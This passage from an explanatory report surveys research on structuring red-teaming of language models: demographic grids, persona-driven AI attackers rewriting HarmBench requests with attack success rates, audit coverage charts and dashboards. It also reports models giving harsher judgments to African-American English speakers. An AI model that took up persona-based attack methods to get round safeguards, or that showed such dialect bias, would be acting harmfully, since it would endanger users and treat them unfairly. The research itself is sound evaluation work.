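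The detailed grid helped reveal a pattern that the organisers could have missed if they had counted race and gender separately. The language model was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any single race or gender, but a statistical model fitted the results better when it included combinations of the two. Exploratory tests suggested that some groups of non-white women fared worse.

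STAR also had members of the targeted group carry out half the attacks, on the theory that they would know the relevant stereotypes better. Their attacks were not significantly more successful than outsiders' attacks.

Matching had a clearer effect on how people judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, against 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The paper's combined figure for outsiders is unreliable, because it is given as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, although the outsiders' rate was 41% for each rule separately. These results suggest that matching changes which answers people count as failures, but not that it leads them to find more kinds of failure.

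### Attacks in character

An organiser can also assign a character instead of a category. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI attackers. The experiment began with up to 150 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used dataset, which GPT-4o rewrote as a particular person might. GPT-4o was also the target and the judge. The study compared this approach with RainbowPlus, an existing method that varies requests by risk category and style of attack. Each version of the experiment produced about 2,000 prompts.

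| Method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 |
| With a political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| With a historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| With generated expert attackers | 23% | 0.62 |
| With generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |

The last column is higher when prompts share fewer words. All four fixed characters raised the success rate and reduced the variety, although the reduction for the stay-at-home mother was tiny. The historical revisionist was by far the most successful attacker, but an organiser who used only him would have got a narrower set of prompts. Generating new characters during the search raised the success rate without reducing variety.

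Varied wording still doesn't mean varied failures. The method looks for a character who suits each request it rewrites, so most of the subject matter still comes from HarmBench, which drew on earlier lists of harms. A yoga instructor character may ask for something dangerous in a new way without revealing a danger that nobody had listed.

In *PersonaTeaming*, a follow-up, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for characters. They argue that a grid lists its dimensions in advance, whereas a language model can work out a character's tone, motives and circumstances as it writes. They concede that invented characters only approximate real people's perspectives, so they built an interface in which 11 industry practitioners wrote their own characters. The practitioners said that the AI's suggestions led them to attacks they wouldn't otherwise have considered. They were also more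 reluctant to escalate harmful requests when they wrote a character in the first person, which could leave gaps that an AI attacker wouldn't leave.

### Showing auditors where others have looked

Auditors can also coordinate among themselves if they know what others have found. In the *WeAudit* study of an image generator, students could open a chart that showed which groups and harms other participants had reported and marked the most and least explored. Twelve of the 45 students said afterwards that the chart had encouraged them to try neglected topics. One looked for harms to disabled people because the chart showed few reports about them, and another began to think of topics that weren't on the chart.

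Race and gender still dominated the reports, and nobody submitted one tagged with both education and disability, or both income and age. The study had no comparison group without the chart, so the distribution might have been even more lopsided without it. A practitioner who reviewed the results suggested paying bonuses for categories nobody had covered yet.

A tally of topics can also overstate what auditors have checked. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures the model produced for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the much better-quality pictures for "Indian people". An auditor who tried only the first prompt would have covered the topic but missed the failure. About three-quarters of the 164 reports compared the results of two prompts.

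Park and colleagues' shopping-assistant experiment shows another weakness of checking off categories. A checklist of attacks would have looked complete with or without AI suggestions, but without them, four kinds of attack were each tried by three or fewer students. With suggestions, each kind was tried by at least four, and the median number of students per kind rose from 10 to 21.5. The suggestions did less to vary the types of failure students looked for. The average number of types each student covered rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which could be chance.

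Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems. The practitioners wanted to know what an audit had covered as well as what it had found, and one asked who had taken part. Park and colleagues showed them a dashboard that included unsuccessful attacks, which let them see how often auditors had tested a category. Finding no failures in a category is reassuring about the attacks tried if there were 300 of them, but is very weak evidence if there were only two. One practitioner worried that AI-generated prompts would "converge upon averages", in which case even a large number of attempts could give false reassurance.

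### Failures that fit no category

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues concluded from their 22 interviews that people who build red-teaming datasets tend to overlook who is using a model, in what context and through what type of interaction. Harm can build up over a long conversation or depend on the user's language and culture, but many datasets consist of single prompts, mostly in English. The interviews are good evidence about how practitioners think about risk, but they can't show how many failures the datasets miss.

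One study shows why coverage depends on the user as well as the topic. Language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. Auditors could test crime and employment thoroughly and still miss this difference if they wrote every prompt in the same dialect.

The main objection to a grid is that it can cover only the categories its designer chose. STAR's own comparison gives this objection some support. Over half of the conversations that users flagged fell into three clusters (advice and recommendations, images and software, and refusals and questions about AI training), compared with only about 2% of STAR's conversations. The difference is partly deliberate, since the organisers had chosen to study social harms, and a refusal may annoy a user without being a safety failure. The red-teamers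 also couldn't upload documents, as some users of real systems can. But a perfectly even search of STAR's grid would still have revealed little about what most often bothered these users.

An open brief also leaves gaps, because people who can test anything still choose from the subjects that occur to them. The instructions for Anthropic's exercise were much less specific, yet only 4% of its conversations fell into the same three clusters. Others can read a grid and notice what is missing, which is much harder to do with the unstated assumptions of thirty auditors.

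Despite this objection, a grid is still worth using, though not on its own. An organiser can test the grid by asking a few auditors to search without seeing it, then sorting the failures they find into its categories. If they find 20 failure modes and five don't fit anywhere, the grid probably leaves out about a quarter of the modes that such auditors can find. The reviewers in Anthropic's exercise got the same kind of evidence about their list of topics when they kept needing the label "Other".

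The check works badly if the auditors think like the person who designed the grid, because they will miss the same things. At the library, another fluent writer like Marta or Owen might judge the grid complete, but a patron who had asked about her card and been sent to the car park could show the staff that the grid needed a new row.
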